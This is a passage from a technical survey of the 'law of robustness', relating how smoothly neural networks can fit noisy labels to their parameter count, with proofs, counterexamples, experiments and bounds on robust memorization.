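They trained two-layer ReLU networks on random inputs with coin-flip labels and kept the networks that memorized the labels. They estimated the Lipschitz constant as the steepest slope at 1,000 fresh random points. In one experiment, n ranged from 100 to 2,000, with many combinations of d and k, and the steepest slope rose roughly in proportion to √(n/k). In another, they fixed n at 10,000 and varied d from 10 to 5,000. The slope stayed roughly constant with k = n and grew in proportion to √d with k = 10n/d.

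These results match the conjecture, but they cover only networks found by training, and much smoother ones might exist. In 2026, Shmalo searched for smoother fits by penalizing an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant during training. On 192 random points in 24 dimensions, wider networks were only slightly smoother. The steepest slope found was 5.5 with 24 neurons, 4.9 with 96 and 4.8 with 384. All three are above √(n/k), which fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The test was small and the penalty indirect, so the result doesn't rule out much smoother networks.

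### One parameter can store a library

The proof of the general theorem relies on counting functions, and the number of parameters is a good substitute for that count only if each parameter has a moderate number of distinguishable values. Suppose a single parameter a selects function number a from a list, blending neighbouring functions when a is not a whole number. This class has p = 1, so √(nd/p) is about 6,900 for an MNIST-sized dataset. Yet, as Bubeck and Sellke point out, the list can contain a close approximation to every smooth function on a bounded region, including one that fits the data.

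The capacity of this class comes from the size of a. By the estimate log N ≥ nd/L², fitting the labels with L = 1 takes a list whose length N has a logarithm of about 47 million, so a needs about 20 million decimal digits. Rescaling a to lie between 0 and 1 moves those digits behind the decimal point, and a tiny change in a then selects a different function. The general theorem excludes both cases by limiting the size of the parameters and how sensitive the output is to them.

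Large weights can also increase the capacity of a two-layer network. According to *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020), a fixed number of neurons with a saw-shaped activation can fit any number of points in general position to any chosen accuracy. A large weight packs the teeth of the saw so tightly that the curve can pass near every label. If the weights are bounded and the fit must have a margin, the capacity is only about kd, up to a logarithmic factor. The saw-shaped network doesn't refute the conjecture, because the function it computes is extremely steep. A counterexample would need huge weights but a function that isn't steep.

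### A counterexample with three layers

Bubeck and Sellke construct such a function with three layers. They divide the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the d coordinates and set aside a thin strip along each boundary. If n is at most 2^d/100, with high probability at least three quarters of the training points lie outside the strips, each in a cell of its own. There are 2^(2^d) ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells. The strips leave enough room between cells to extend each assignment to a function on the whole sphere with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2). One of these functions matches the labels of all the isolated points, which brings the error below the noise level.

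Kolmogorov and Arnold proved that one can build any continuous function of d variables from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Each function in the library is therefore a two-layer network with its own activation. Bubeck and Sellke combine these into one network by placing all the activations on separate intervals of the number line to form one activation. Fixed shifts select the intervals, and a third layer, controlled by a single adjustable parameter a, selects the function.

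For d = 60 and about 10¹⁶ training points, the strips are wide enough to keep the Lipschitz constant below about 46,000. With p = 1, √(nd/p) is about 830 million. The general theorem still holds because a can be as large as 2^(2^d), and the logarithm of that number is large enough to bring the theorem's lower bound below the actual Lipschitz constant.

This network has more than 2^(2^d) fixed components, so no one could build it. Bubeck and Sellke could not describe its activation explicitly, and they left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction. The trick also fails on a computer that stores each weight in 16 bits. But the example proves that a general law covering three-layer networks must include some limit on the weights.

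### Bounding the weights directly

Another approach is to restrict the conjecture to networks with small weights. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, considered two-layer networks whose vector of output weights has length at most A and whose neurons each have an input-weight vector of length at most B. Their bound is

L ≥ (0.007/(AB)) · √(n/k)

and they describe it as resolving the conjecture for bounded weights.

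If A and B are fixed, this bound has the conjectured form, but they cannot both stay fixed as n/k grows. The proof uses the fact that the best correlation such a network can achieve with random labels is, on average, at most AB√(k/n). A network that fits every label has a correlation of 1, so AB must be at least about √(n/k). With A and B held constant, a network with far fewer than n neurons therefore can't fit the labels at all. Substituting the minimum value of AB into the bound makes its right-hand side at most about 0.007, whatever n and k are. Any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on the unit sphere already has L ≥ 1, so the bound adds nothing.

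The same problem affects Husain and Balle's result for deeper networks. They conclude that a smooth fit needs about log n layers, but with the weight limits they assume, any fit needs that many. Their method measures how well the whole class of networks can match random labels, which doesn't depend on whether the functions are smooth. The estimate Bubeck and Sellke use avoids this problem because it covers only functions with Lipschitz constant at most L.

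Keeping the weights small is also different from keeping the Lipschitz constant small. A network's total weight is the sum, over its neurons, of the absolute value of the output weight times the length of the input-weight vector. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) constructs networks that fit the data with close to the minimum number of neurons, about n/d, and close to the minimum total weight. Keeping the total weight low therefore requires few extra neurons, while the conjecture implies that keeping the Lipschitz constant low requires about d times the minimum number.

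### Kinks that cannot cancel

In July 2026, Shmalo proved the conjecture, up to one logarithm, for all activations made of finitely many straight pieces, with no limit on the weights. For ReLU, every two-layer network that fits below the noise level by a margin ε satisfies, with high probability,

L ≥ cε · √( n / ((k + 1) log(C(k + 1)nd/ε)) )

where c and C are constants. The inputs can come from the unit sphere in three or more dimensions or from a bell-curve distribution.

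If the weights are unlimited, no finite grid can cover the possible parameter settings. Shmalo gets around this by describing the function by its kinks. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of the hyperplane where w·x + b = 0 and rises at a constant slope on the other. The slope changes by a fixed amount at the hyperplane, and this amount is the size of the kink.

Very different weights can produce the same function. Two neurons that share a hyperplane and have kinks of 1,000,000 and −999,999 act like one neuron with a kink of 1. Shmalo therefore merges all neurons that share a hyperplane and drops any group whose kinks sum to zero. If a neuron's hyperplane does not cross the set of inputs, the neuron is linear on that set, and Shmalo puts it into a separate linear term.

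Each remaining kink then has its own hyperplane. Each of these hyperplanes contains a point that lies on none of the others, because two different hyperplanes meet, if at all, in a set of lower dimension, and finitely many such sets cannot cover a hyperplane. Near that point every other neuron is linear, so the slope of f across the hyperplane jumps by exactly the size of this one kink. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the slopes on both sides lie between −L and L, so the kink has size at most 2L. On the sphere the limit is looser for hyperplanes that cut off only a small cap, but it still depends only on L and the position of the hyperplane.

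A large kink makes the function steep somewhere even if another kink nearly cancels it. Kinks of 10,000 and −10,000 on two almost identical hyperplanes leave a thin region between them where the slope is about 10,000. Shmalo tested 27 random networks, some with pairs like this added, and in every network the largest kink was at most twice the steepest slope found.

A smooth function's kinks are thus bounded however large the original weights were, and a bound on the linear term follows. Each kink takes about d numbers to describe its direction, position and size, so a finite grid of functions suffices, and the logarithm of the number of functions in the grid is about kd times a logarithmic factor. The union bound then works as in the general theorem. A variant of the result counts only the distinct kinks of the final function, up to n of them. A network with a million neurons but 1,000 distinct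 kinks is therefore subject to the bound for about 1,000 neurons.

The argument fails on a circle, where d = 2. A line crosses the circle at only two points, and other kinks can occur at both. Shmalo gives an example with four neurons in which an equal downward jump cancels every upward jump in slope, so the kinks can be arbitrarily large compared with L.

### What remains open

For k = n = 60,000 and d = 784, the logarithm weakens the bound by a factor of about five, ignoring constants. Shmalo removes n from the logarithm when n is at least of order kd² log(kd), but MNIST doesn't meet this condition because d² alone is 614,656, about ten times the number of training images. The conjectured bound, which has no logarithm, holds trivially when k is a large enough fraction of n, since L is at least 1 anyway. For somewhat smaller networks, Shmalo reduces the conjecture to a single unproved inequality.

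Smooth activations are harder, because large weights can cancel gently. Consider two neurons that together compute

(ψ(u·x + η) − ψ(u·x)) / η

where u is a fixed direction and η is a small number. Their output weights are 1/η and −1/η. As η shrinks, the weights grow without limit, but the function just approaches the slope of ψ. With η equal to one millionth, each output weight is a million in size and the function can still be gentle, so a small L no longer limits the numbers needed to describe the network.

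Shmalo proved the conjecture for exact fits with any Lipschitz activation when the network has one or two neurons and n exceeds d by more than a logarithmic factor. The result extends to three neurons if d is also larger than a multiple of log(nd). The proof works because such small networks depend on only a few directions of the input, and some points with opposite labels almost coincide along those directions. The conjecture is still open for smooth activations at general width with unlimited weights. The general theorem covers these networks when their weights are at most polynomially large, as they are in practice.

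## How the result changes with the data, the loss and the measure of smoothness

The general theorem assumes noisy labels and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, and it uses squared error to measure fit and the Lipschitz constant to measure smoothness. Changing any one of these conditions can weaken the law, and some changes remove it.

### Bounded data of any kind

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang assume only that the inputs lie in the unit ball. Their proof has the same steps as the general theorem, but it has to start from a weaker fact about smooth functions. For arbitrary inputs in the ball, the chance that f deviates from its average by t or more is at most

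2 exp(−t² / (8L²))

Under isoperimetry, the exponent also contains a factor of d. Without that factor, the same calculation gives L ≥ ε√(n/p), up to constants and logarithms.

This bound is nearly trivial. Any function with values between −1 and 1, smooth or not, satisfies the same kind of inequality with t²/2 in the exponent. Von Berg and colleagues point out that for inputs of diameter 2, smoothness improves on this only when L is below 1, but a function that outputs both +1 and −1 on the unit ball has L of at least 1. The parameter count also shows that the bound is weak. Any such fit takes at least about nε² parameters, and the bound ε√(n/p) equals 1 at that size and is smaller for larger models.

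Some high-dimensional data can nevertheless be fitted smoothly with far fewer than nd parameters, so the loss of the factor d is real. Suppose the inputs lie on an m-dimensional sphere inside the space of all images. A lookup table of bumps then needs m coordinates for each centre, so it has about nm parameters. Random points on such a sphere stay at least a fixed distance apart when m is a moderate multiple of log n. About n log n parameters therefore give a smooth fit, however many pixels the images have.

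Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that about n parameters may be enough to fit general data smoothly. A weak lower bound cannot establish this, and it is false for isoperimetric data. They also describe their bound as tight because a two-layer construction achieves √(n/k), but k there counts neurons, each of which has about d parameters.

### When the points crowd together

Their other bound has no p in it. For any bounded distribution and any model, fitting below the noise level requires

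L ≥ ε · n^(1/d)

up to a constant. The reason is crowding. If n points in the unit ball are all at least r apart, then balls of radius r/2 around them do not overlap, and comparing volumes gives n ≤ (1 + 2/r)^d. Some points must therefore be within about 2/(n^(1/d) − 1) of each other. With enough points, many are this close to a neighbour, and label noise gives some of these pairs conflicting labels. A function that fits both labels of such a pair has a slope of about n^(1/d), and extra parameters cannot change that. The order is the best possible, since n points spread evenly through the ball allow a fit with L of at most 2n^(1/d).

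For n = 60,000 and d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so crowding has almost no effect. For n^(1/d) to reach 2, the dataset would need 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 237 digits. If n grows exponentially with d, n^(1/d) stays constant, so this bound rules out smooth fits only when n grows faster than exponentially. The bound matters more for data with few dimensions. If the inputs varied in only ten directions, n^(1/d) would be 3.0 for 60,000 examples. But the constant in the proof is below 1/768, so the proved inequality would still add nothing at that size.

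*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) obtained the same order, n^(1/d), for a loss that takes the largest squared error within a fixed distance of each input.

Wu, Huang and Zhang call this effect a curse of big data, and suggest using fewer training examples or adding input coordinates that spread the examples out. Coordinates from new measurements could separate examples that look alike. But coordinates computed from the existing input can separate two nearby inputs only if the computation is itself steep, and the combined model is then as steep as before. More data also harms only a model that fits every error, and it helps a model that averages over neighbouring examples.

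They also prove that learning can fail when there is too little data. If n is less than half of 4^d, then for any learning method that returns functions with L = 1, there is a distribution on which its expected error exceeds the noise level by at least 1/4. This bound is for the worst-case distribution, where the label can change arbitrarily from one small region to the next.

### Heavier tails, uneven mixtures and dependent samples

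Between isoperimetry and no assumption at all lies the Poincaré inequality. It limits the variance of a function to a constant times its average squared slope, here divided by d. An example is a distribution whose coordinates are independent and have two-sided exponential tails. Under this inequality, the chance that a smooth function deviates from its average falls like exp(−t√d/L) instead of exp(−t²d/L²). The probability that one function fits n coin-flip labels is then about exp(−n√d/L), and the union bound gives

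L ≥ n√d / p

Bubeck and Sellke note this weaker law. It agrees with √(nd/p) at p = n but falls faster as p grows. For an MNIST-sized dataset, it reaches 1 at 1.7 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the full law.

In November 2026, Peter proved that exponential tails are enough for the full rate √(nd/p) if p times its logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. He also proved that some limit of this kind is necessary. The gain over the weaker rate n√d/p is modest, because within that limit the two rates differ by a factor of at most √61, or about eight, when both include the logarithm. If the logarithmic factor is 28, the limit allows only about two parameters per example. For heavily overparameterized models on such data, only the weaker rate remains.

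Peter's result covers log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the uniform distribution on any convex body. If no direction has a variance much above 1/d, the bound weakens further only by a factor of about √(log d).

A refinement for mixtures uses the weighted average of the components' isoperimetry constants instead of the worst one. Suppose 99% of the data comes from components with c = 1 and 1% from a component with c = 100. The bound on L is proportional to 1/√c, so the worst constant weakens it by a factor of ten. The average constant is 1.99, which weakens it by a factor of only about 1.4.

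The original proof also requires independent examples, which rules out successive frames of a video, for instance. Peter obtains the same rate for inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input depends on the past only through the previous one. The proof relies mainly on the noise in the labels remaining independent once the inputs are fixed. But the theorem requires n to be at least 2,700 times p, even before the logarithmic factor, so it doesn't cover any overparameterized model.

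### Labels without noise

The law can fail when the labels have no noise. Suppose each label is exactly u·x, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. A linear model with d parameters then fits any number of examples with L = 1. With MNIST's dimension and number of training examples, the model has 784 parameters, while nd is 47 million.

The law weakens gradually as the noise decreases. The journal version of the theorem gives L ≥ σ√(nd/p) for a model that interpolates, so keeping L near 1 takes about σ²nd parameters. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If 3.3% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, σ² is 0.13, and σ²nd is 6 million for a dataset the size of MNIST.

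A simple construction explains this scaling. It starts with a small, smooth model of the correct rule and adds a bump at each mislabelled example. With 1,980 wrong labels among 60,000, the bumps need about 1.6 million parameters. That is about a quarter of the 6 million, a difference well within the constant factors left out of the law. How much the law implies for a real dataset depends on how many of its labels a model has to treat as exceptions.

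Bubeck and Sellke believe that some version of the law may hold without noise. It would have to be about the functions that training algorithms find, because a class of functions can contain a small, smooth, perfect model that training never finds.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to this loss and to the wider family of Bregman divergences. Each member of the family comes from a convex function φ. The loss for predicting q when the label is y is the height of φ at y above its tangent at q:

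D(y, q) = φ(y) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q)·(y − q)

This is the squared error (y − q)² when φ(t) = t², and the cross-entropy when φ is the sum of q_j log q_j over the classes.

These are essentially the losses for which the best prediction is always the average label g(x), whatever the distribution. The noise level is then the expected loss of g, which doesn't depend on any model. For cross-entropy, it is the entropy of the label given the input. With two classes and one label in ten flipped, that entropy is 0.325, so a model with an average training loss of 0.1 has fitted below the noise level.

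The proof generalizes the expansion of the squared error. For each example,

D(y, f) = D(y, g) + D(g, f) − (y − g)·(∇φ(f) − ∇φ(g))

D(g, f) cannot be negative, and D(y, g) averages to the noise level. A model's loss can therefore fall well below the noise level only if ∇φ(f) correlates with the noise y − g. If φ is well behaved on the range of the model's outputs, ∇φ(f) is smooth in the input whenever f is, so isoperimetry limits its correlation with the noise as before. Bubeck and Sellke's generalization bound already covered other losses, but only for models with a single output.

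For K classes, Das and colleagues obtain

L ≥ (ε/K) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. Their theorem requires every class to have at least some minimum probability α at every input. Even a perfectly clear photograph of a cat must have some chance of the label "truck". The value of α affects only the number of examples required, and only through its logarithm, but the condition excludes datasets in which some labels are certain.

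With 1,000 classes, the factor 1/K lowers the bound as much as a millionfold increase in p would. For squared error, Peter improves the factor to 1/√K, and removes it if the noise doesn't depend on the input. He also shows that no such factor is needed if smoothness is measured by the square root of the sum of the squares of the outputs' individual Lipschitz constants.

### From scores to decision boundaries

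Squared error and cross-entropy both fix the scale of a model's scores. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 reduces the Lipschitz constant by the same factor but raises the training loss far above the noise level. The division doesn't change accuracy, because the predicted label depends only on the sign of the score, or on which class has the highest one. A classifier with 100% training accuracy can therefore have scores with an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant, however close its decision boundary is to the data.

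Von Berg and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average distance to the decision boundary, which they call class stability and write as S. Rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

The proof applies isoperimetry to the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive where the label is +1 and negative where it is −1. Moving an input by some distance changes its signed distance by at most that much, so this function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 even though the classifier jumps. Isoperimetry implies that few inputs lie much closer to the boundary than the average distance S. The classifier therefore agrees on most inputs with a function that rises from −1 to +1 with a slope of about 2/S. Replacing L with 1/S in the bound gives the limit √(p/(nd)) on the average distance.

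This argument works only if the input space is connected and the region labelled +1 includes its boundary. Without those conditions, von Berg and colleagues prove only that S ≤ p/(n√d), up to constants, which allows a constant average distance once p reaches n√d. Both bounds apply to networks that are discontinuous by design, such as those that round their internal values to a few levels.

These results apply only to finite classes. When the parameters vary continuously, the usual grid argument fails because a tiny change in a parameter can flip every label. For example, the score w·tanh(x) has its boundary at x = 0 for every nonzero w, but moving w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses all the predictions. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use a second measure for infinite classes, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This measure is never larger than S, does not change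 when the scores are rescaled, and obeys the same law up to a logarithmic factor.

Isoperimetry also limits S directly, whatever the size of the model. If the inputs come from a single sphere and the two labels are equally common, the boundary divides the sphere in half, and nearly all points lie close to it. A flat cut through the centre gives the largest average distance to the boundary, which is about 0.03 for d = 784. The average distance can stay constant as d grows only if one label covers nearly all of the distribution, or if the data is a mixture and the boundary runs between components.

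### Stability in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues measured both quantities in networks trained to at least 99% training accuracy. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. Each experiment used five random seeds. To estimate S, they ran several attacks on each test image, with limits from 0.01 to 2 on the Euclidean size of the change, and recorded the smallest change that altered the network's label.

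On CIFAR-10, the stability of the fully connected networks rose with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy and the scores' average size relative to their Lipschitz constant followed the same pattern, but standard measures based on the size of the weights did not. The convolutional networks showed a similar rise in stability. MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1 did too, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend on smooth scores.

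Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 50%, far below what better designs achieve. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the limits of the task. Images lie at a finite average distance from even an ideal classifier's boundary, and pushing the boundary further away would misclassify some of them. They argue that the relevant ideal for these networks is the best classifier a fully connected network can learn.

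In the eight-layer networks on MNIST, stability rose with width when every network trained for seven passes through the data. When training stopped at 99% accuracy instead, stability fell with width among the narrower networks. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes to reach 99%, while the widest needed two, and cross-entropy training keeps increasing the margins after the labels are correct. Stability also rose with width among very wide networks, up to a width of 16,384, which all needed about the same number of passes.

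These results agree with the law in direction but do not test its rate. The widest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, while nd is 154 million, so stability levelled off well before the size at which the law would permit a constant distance. This is consistent with the law, which sets only an upper limit on stability. The measurements also have errors in both directions. An attack that misses the nearest boundary point overstates the distance, which would exaggerate the trend if wide networks are harder to attack. Images whose predicted class no attack could change were assigned a distance of 2, which understates the distance for the largest networks, where most of these failures occurred.

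Von Berg and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on a linear classification task with 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs, and increased the variance of the inputs. At small variances, stability rose with network width and then levelled off. At larger variances, it rose and fell irregularly as width increased, and declined for the widest networks. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry, and call for broader tests.

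Increasing the variance of every coordinate equally only rescales the inputs, which multiplies the distance to any given boundary and the law's limit on that distance by the same factor. The law therefore predicts the same curve at every variance, apart from its scale. The shape probably changes because larger inputs affect training, or because the range of attack sizes stays fixed as the inputs grow.

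### Average slope

A law of robustness still holds if we average distances over inputs, but not if we average slopes. The counterexample is the lookup table of cones from the proof of tightness, which has slope 2 within a distance of 1/2 of each training point and slope 0 everywhere else. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, the regions around 60,000 training points together cover less than 10⁻²⁴⁰ of the surface. The average squared slope is therefore also below about 10⁻²⁴⁰, although the function fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

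Smaller networks can have tiny average slopes too. In a two-layer network, one neuron can fit a group of m examples that share a label. If its weight vector is the sum of the m inputs, the neuron's weighted sum is close to 1 at each of them but only about √(m/d) in size at a typical input. With a threshold of 1/2, the neuron is active on a fraction of about exp(−d/(8m)) of the sphere. Larger groups require fewer neurons but make each one steeper, which raises the network's steepest slope. The average squared slope stays almost the same, and remains tiny, as long as d/m is large compared with log n.

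The Poincaré inequality gives a lower bound on the average squared slope, but Bubeck and Sellke note that this bound is proportional to the variance of the function, which can be exponentially small. Das and colleagues list a law for local measures of steepness as an open problem.

### Total weight

The Barron norm is another measure of smoothness, used for two-layer networks. For ReLU networks, a function's Barron norm is roughly the smallest total weight with which a network of any width can represent it. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* shows that fitting random labels requires a total weight of about √n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of neurons. A network of total weight W can achieve a correlation of only about W/√n with random labels, and a perfect fit requires a correlation of 1.

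The same work introduces the harmonic network, which is built by adding neurons in small groups and nearly reaches this minimum with few of them. An older construction of similar size, the Baum network, has a total weight of at least n√n on random data. For 60,000 examples, √n is 245 and n√n is about 15 million. Large weights are therefore a defect of particular constructions and can be avoided without adding neurons.

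One network can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than another but a larger total weight. The smooth ReLU network with one neuron per training example has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, but its total weight is 10n, or 600,000. The total weight includes every neuron, whereas the neurons are active in separate small regions, so their slopes never add up at any one input. A harmonic network with not much more than n/d neurons has a far smaller total weight, but if the two-layer conjecture holds, its Lipschitz constant must be close to √d, or 28.

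### Largest pixel change

Robustness tests often limit the largest change to any one pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. The largest change is never greater than the Euclidean length, so a function's slope per unit of largest change is at least its Euclidean slope. The lower bound √(nd/p) therefore still holds, but it is too weak to be useful. In the law's units, a typical coordinate has size 1/√d, so protection against changing every pixel by a fixed fraction of its typical size requires a slope of at most about √d. The bound rules out such a slope only when p is below n. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a proper version of the law holds for this measure, but they did not prove one.

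## Robustness at the training points and on new inputs

A Lipschitz bound applies to the whole input space, but people usually want something weaker. Robust memorization means giving the correct label at every point within a fixed distance of each training example. Robust generalization means labeling new inputs correctly even when they are slightly perturbed.

A model that fits labels of +1 and −1 with Lipschitz constant L robustly memorizes its training set out to a distance of 1/L. But a robust memorizer can be extremely steep between the training points, so the law of robustness does not determine how many parameters robust memorization takes. The law has even less bearing on robustness at new inputs.

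### Memorizing n points with √n parameters

If it doesn't have to be robust, a deep network can memorize n examples with far fewer than n parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs a ReLU network that memorizes n examples with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, provided the points are not extremely close together. The network has about √n layers and is 12 neurons wide.

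The first layer projects every input onto a line and stretches the line until neighbouring training points are at least 2 apart. Rounding then gives each training point its own whole number. Vardi and colleagues sort the points along the line, divide them into groups, and build two long integers for each group. One contains the binary digits of the group's rounded positions, joined end to end, and the other contains the digits of its labels in the same form. The network selects the integers for the input's group and extracts their digits layer by layer. When it reaches a position that matches the input, it outputs the corresponding label.

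For 60,000 points in the unit ball of 784 dimensions, at least 1 apart, the recipe gives about 800 groups of about 74 points. Each position takes 41 binary digits, so each position integer has about 3,000 digits. The network's weights encode these integers, which lets a few parameters hold many labels. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with only √n parameters must have such precise weights, with about √n bits each. The total is then about n bits, the same as the information in n coin-flip labels. If each weight has 16 bits, a fixed network design needs at least 3,750 parameters to fit every possible labelling of 60,000 points.

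The minimum number of parameters also depends on depth, and is about n/D for a network with D layers. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, show that one can trade width for depth as long as their product stays near √n, up to logarithmic factors. They also cite a proof that about n parameters are again necessary if the points can be exponentially close together.

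None of this contradicts the law. For deep networks the law replaces p with Dp, which is about n here, so it still requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d. The constructed network is far steeper, because its output depends only on the input's position along the line. The positions of 60,000 points in the unit ball all lie in an interval of length 2, so neighbours are on average at most 0.000033 apart. Shifting an image by that distance in the right direction gives it its neighbour's position, and the network then outputs the neighbour's label.

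### Protecting a ball around each training point

Let s be half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, and let r be the radius around each training point within which the label must stay correct. The ratio ρ = r/s lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1, the balls of radius r around the closest differently labelled points touch, and no continuous function can fit both. Only the ratio matters, because rescaling the inputs changes r and s by the same factor.

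Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give bounds for the whole range of ratios. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the d weights needed to read the input, the following numbers of parameters are enough for any dataset:

- √n if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d)
- n · d^(1/4) · √ρ if ρ is between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d)
- n · d² · ρ⁴ if ρ is larger

In the middle range, the network may still be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. The table shows the values of these formulas, and of the lower bounds that Kim and colleagues prove, for a dataset with MNIST's n and d. The values include the d input weights but ignore constants and logarithms.

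| Ratio ρ | Parameters that suffice | Parameters that some dataset requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 million | 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 billion | 155,000 |

Robustness is known to require no extra parameters only in the first range, which ends at a ratio of about one eight-millionth for these values of n and d. Changes within a ball that small are too small for an image file to record. For larger ratios, the two bounds differ. At a ratio of 0.001, the proved minimum number of parameters is no higher than without robustness, so it is unknown whether robustness requires more.

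The construction starts by projecting the inputs onto m dimensions. This shrinks the distances between training points by a factor of about √(m/d), but not the radius r of the balls around them. When ρ is tiny, the balls stay apart even with m as small as log n. Kim and colleagues lay a grid over the projected space so that each ball falls inside one cell, number the cells, and memorize their labels using the method of Vardi and colleagues. Larger balls may cross cell walls, so the network handles the points in groups, shifting the grid so that the current group's balls lie inside cells. The small errors arise because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump at a wall. To keep still larger balls apart, m must grow in proportion to ρ²d, and a layer of that width has about ρ⁴d² weights.

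A simple dataset shows why robustness requires a wide first layer. The origin is labeled −1 and the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes are labeled +1, so s = 1/2 and r = ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons responds to at most m directions of the input. The squared lengths of the d unit vectors' projections onto the span of these directions add up to at most m, so at least one projection has length at most √(m/d). If √(m/d) is less than ρ, the ball around that unit vector contains an input with the same first-layer output as some input in the ball around the origin, and the network gives both the same label. Robustness therefore requires m to be at least ρ²d. For d = 784 and ρ = 1/2, this means 196 neurons with 784 weights each, or about 154,000 weights.

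At ρ = 1/2, the number of parameters known to suffice is about 15,000 times the number known to be necessary. Some of the difference arises because Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only nonzero weights and prove that about nd of them (47 million for MNIST) suffice for any ratio below 1/2. The lookup table of cones, with each cone reaching out to distance s, also takes about nd numbers, and it gives the correct sign throughout every ball for any ratio below 1. The higher figure is therefore probably due to fully connected networks, or to the construction used to prove it, rather than to robust memorization itself.

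Earlier constructions were larger. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 construction by Yu, Gao and Zhang uses about nd² parameters for every ratio. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that a width of d + 6 and a depth of about nd log d are enough for every ratio. A fully connected network of that shape has about nd³ weights.

Egosi and colleagues focus mainly on narrower networks. They prove that a width of order log n is necessary and sufficient to keep the protected ratio from shrinking as n grows. With a fixed width k, the largest ratio that can be guaranteed falls like n^(−2/k), so no memorizing network of width 12 can stay robust on ever larger datasets. However, the constant in this limit is so large that, for k = 12, the limit rules nothing out until the dataset has more than 10²² points.

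### Where the factor of d comes from

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible pattern. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, consider classes that can fit any labels on any n points more than 2r apart, with the correct label everywhere within distance r of each point. They prove that such a class has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Fitting the labels at the points alone requires a VC dimension of only about n.

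Let v be any list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and suppose v is a training point labelled +1 and −v is one labelled −1. Half the distance between them is √d. The unit vector along axis j is at distance √(d−1) from v if the j-th entry of v is +1, and at the same distance from −v if the entry is −1. If the protected radius is larger than √(d−1), the model must label that unit vector with the j-th entry of v. Since v can be any such list, the class can label the d unit vectors in every pattern. Placing n/2 such pairs far apart gives nd/2 points that the class can label in every pattern.

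The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about Dp, up to a logarithmic factor. Robust memorization of this kind therefore requires Dp to be at least about nd, the same condition the law imposes on deep networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke describe the result as a restricted version of their law for that case. It assumes neither label noise nor isoperimetry, but it covers only network designs that can robustly memorize every well-separated dataset, whereas the law applies to a single random dataset.

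The extra factor of d in this bound is also proved only for balls that nearly touch. For d = 784, the pair argument requires a ratio ρ of at least √(783/784), or about 0.9994. For smaller ratios, Kim and colleagues obtain a VC dimension of order n/(1 − ρ²), which at ρ = 1/2 is only a third more than n. It's unknown how much of the extra factor remains at moderate radii.

### New inputs can require exponential size

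Suppose that all possible inputs of class A, not only those in the training set, lie at least 2s from all inputs of class B. A smooth and robust classifier then always exists:

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, B) + dist(x, A))

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of a class. This function is +1 on A and −1 on B, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/s, and its sign is correct at every distance below s from either class. But a network of moderate size may be unable to express it. Li and colleagues prove that for some data, high robust accuracy takes a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even though a linear rule classifies the unperturbed inputs perfectly.

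The construction is easiest to follow when perturbations are measured by the largest change to any coordinate, with s = 0.1 and d = 784. Each of the first 783 coordinates takes one of five evenly spaced values, giving 5⁷⁸³, or about 10⁵⁴⁷, grid points. The last coordinate is 1/2 plus or minus a tiny amount, and the label is the sign of that amount. Without perturbations, a classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above 1/2. A perturbation larger than the tiny amount can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2, and the classifier must then work out the label from the other 783 coordinates.

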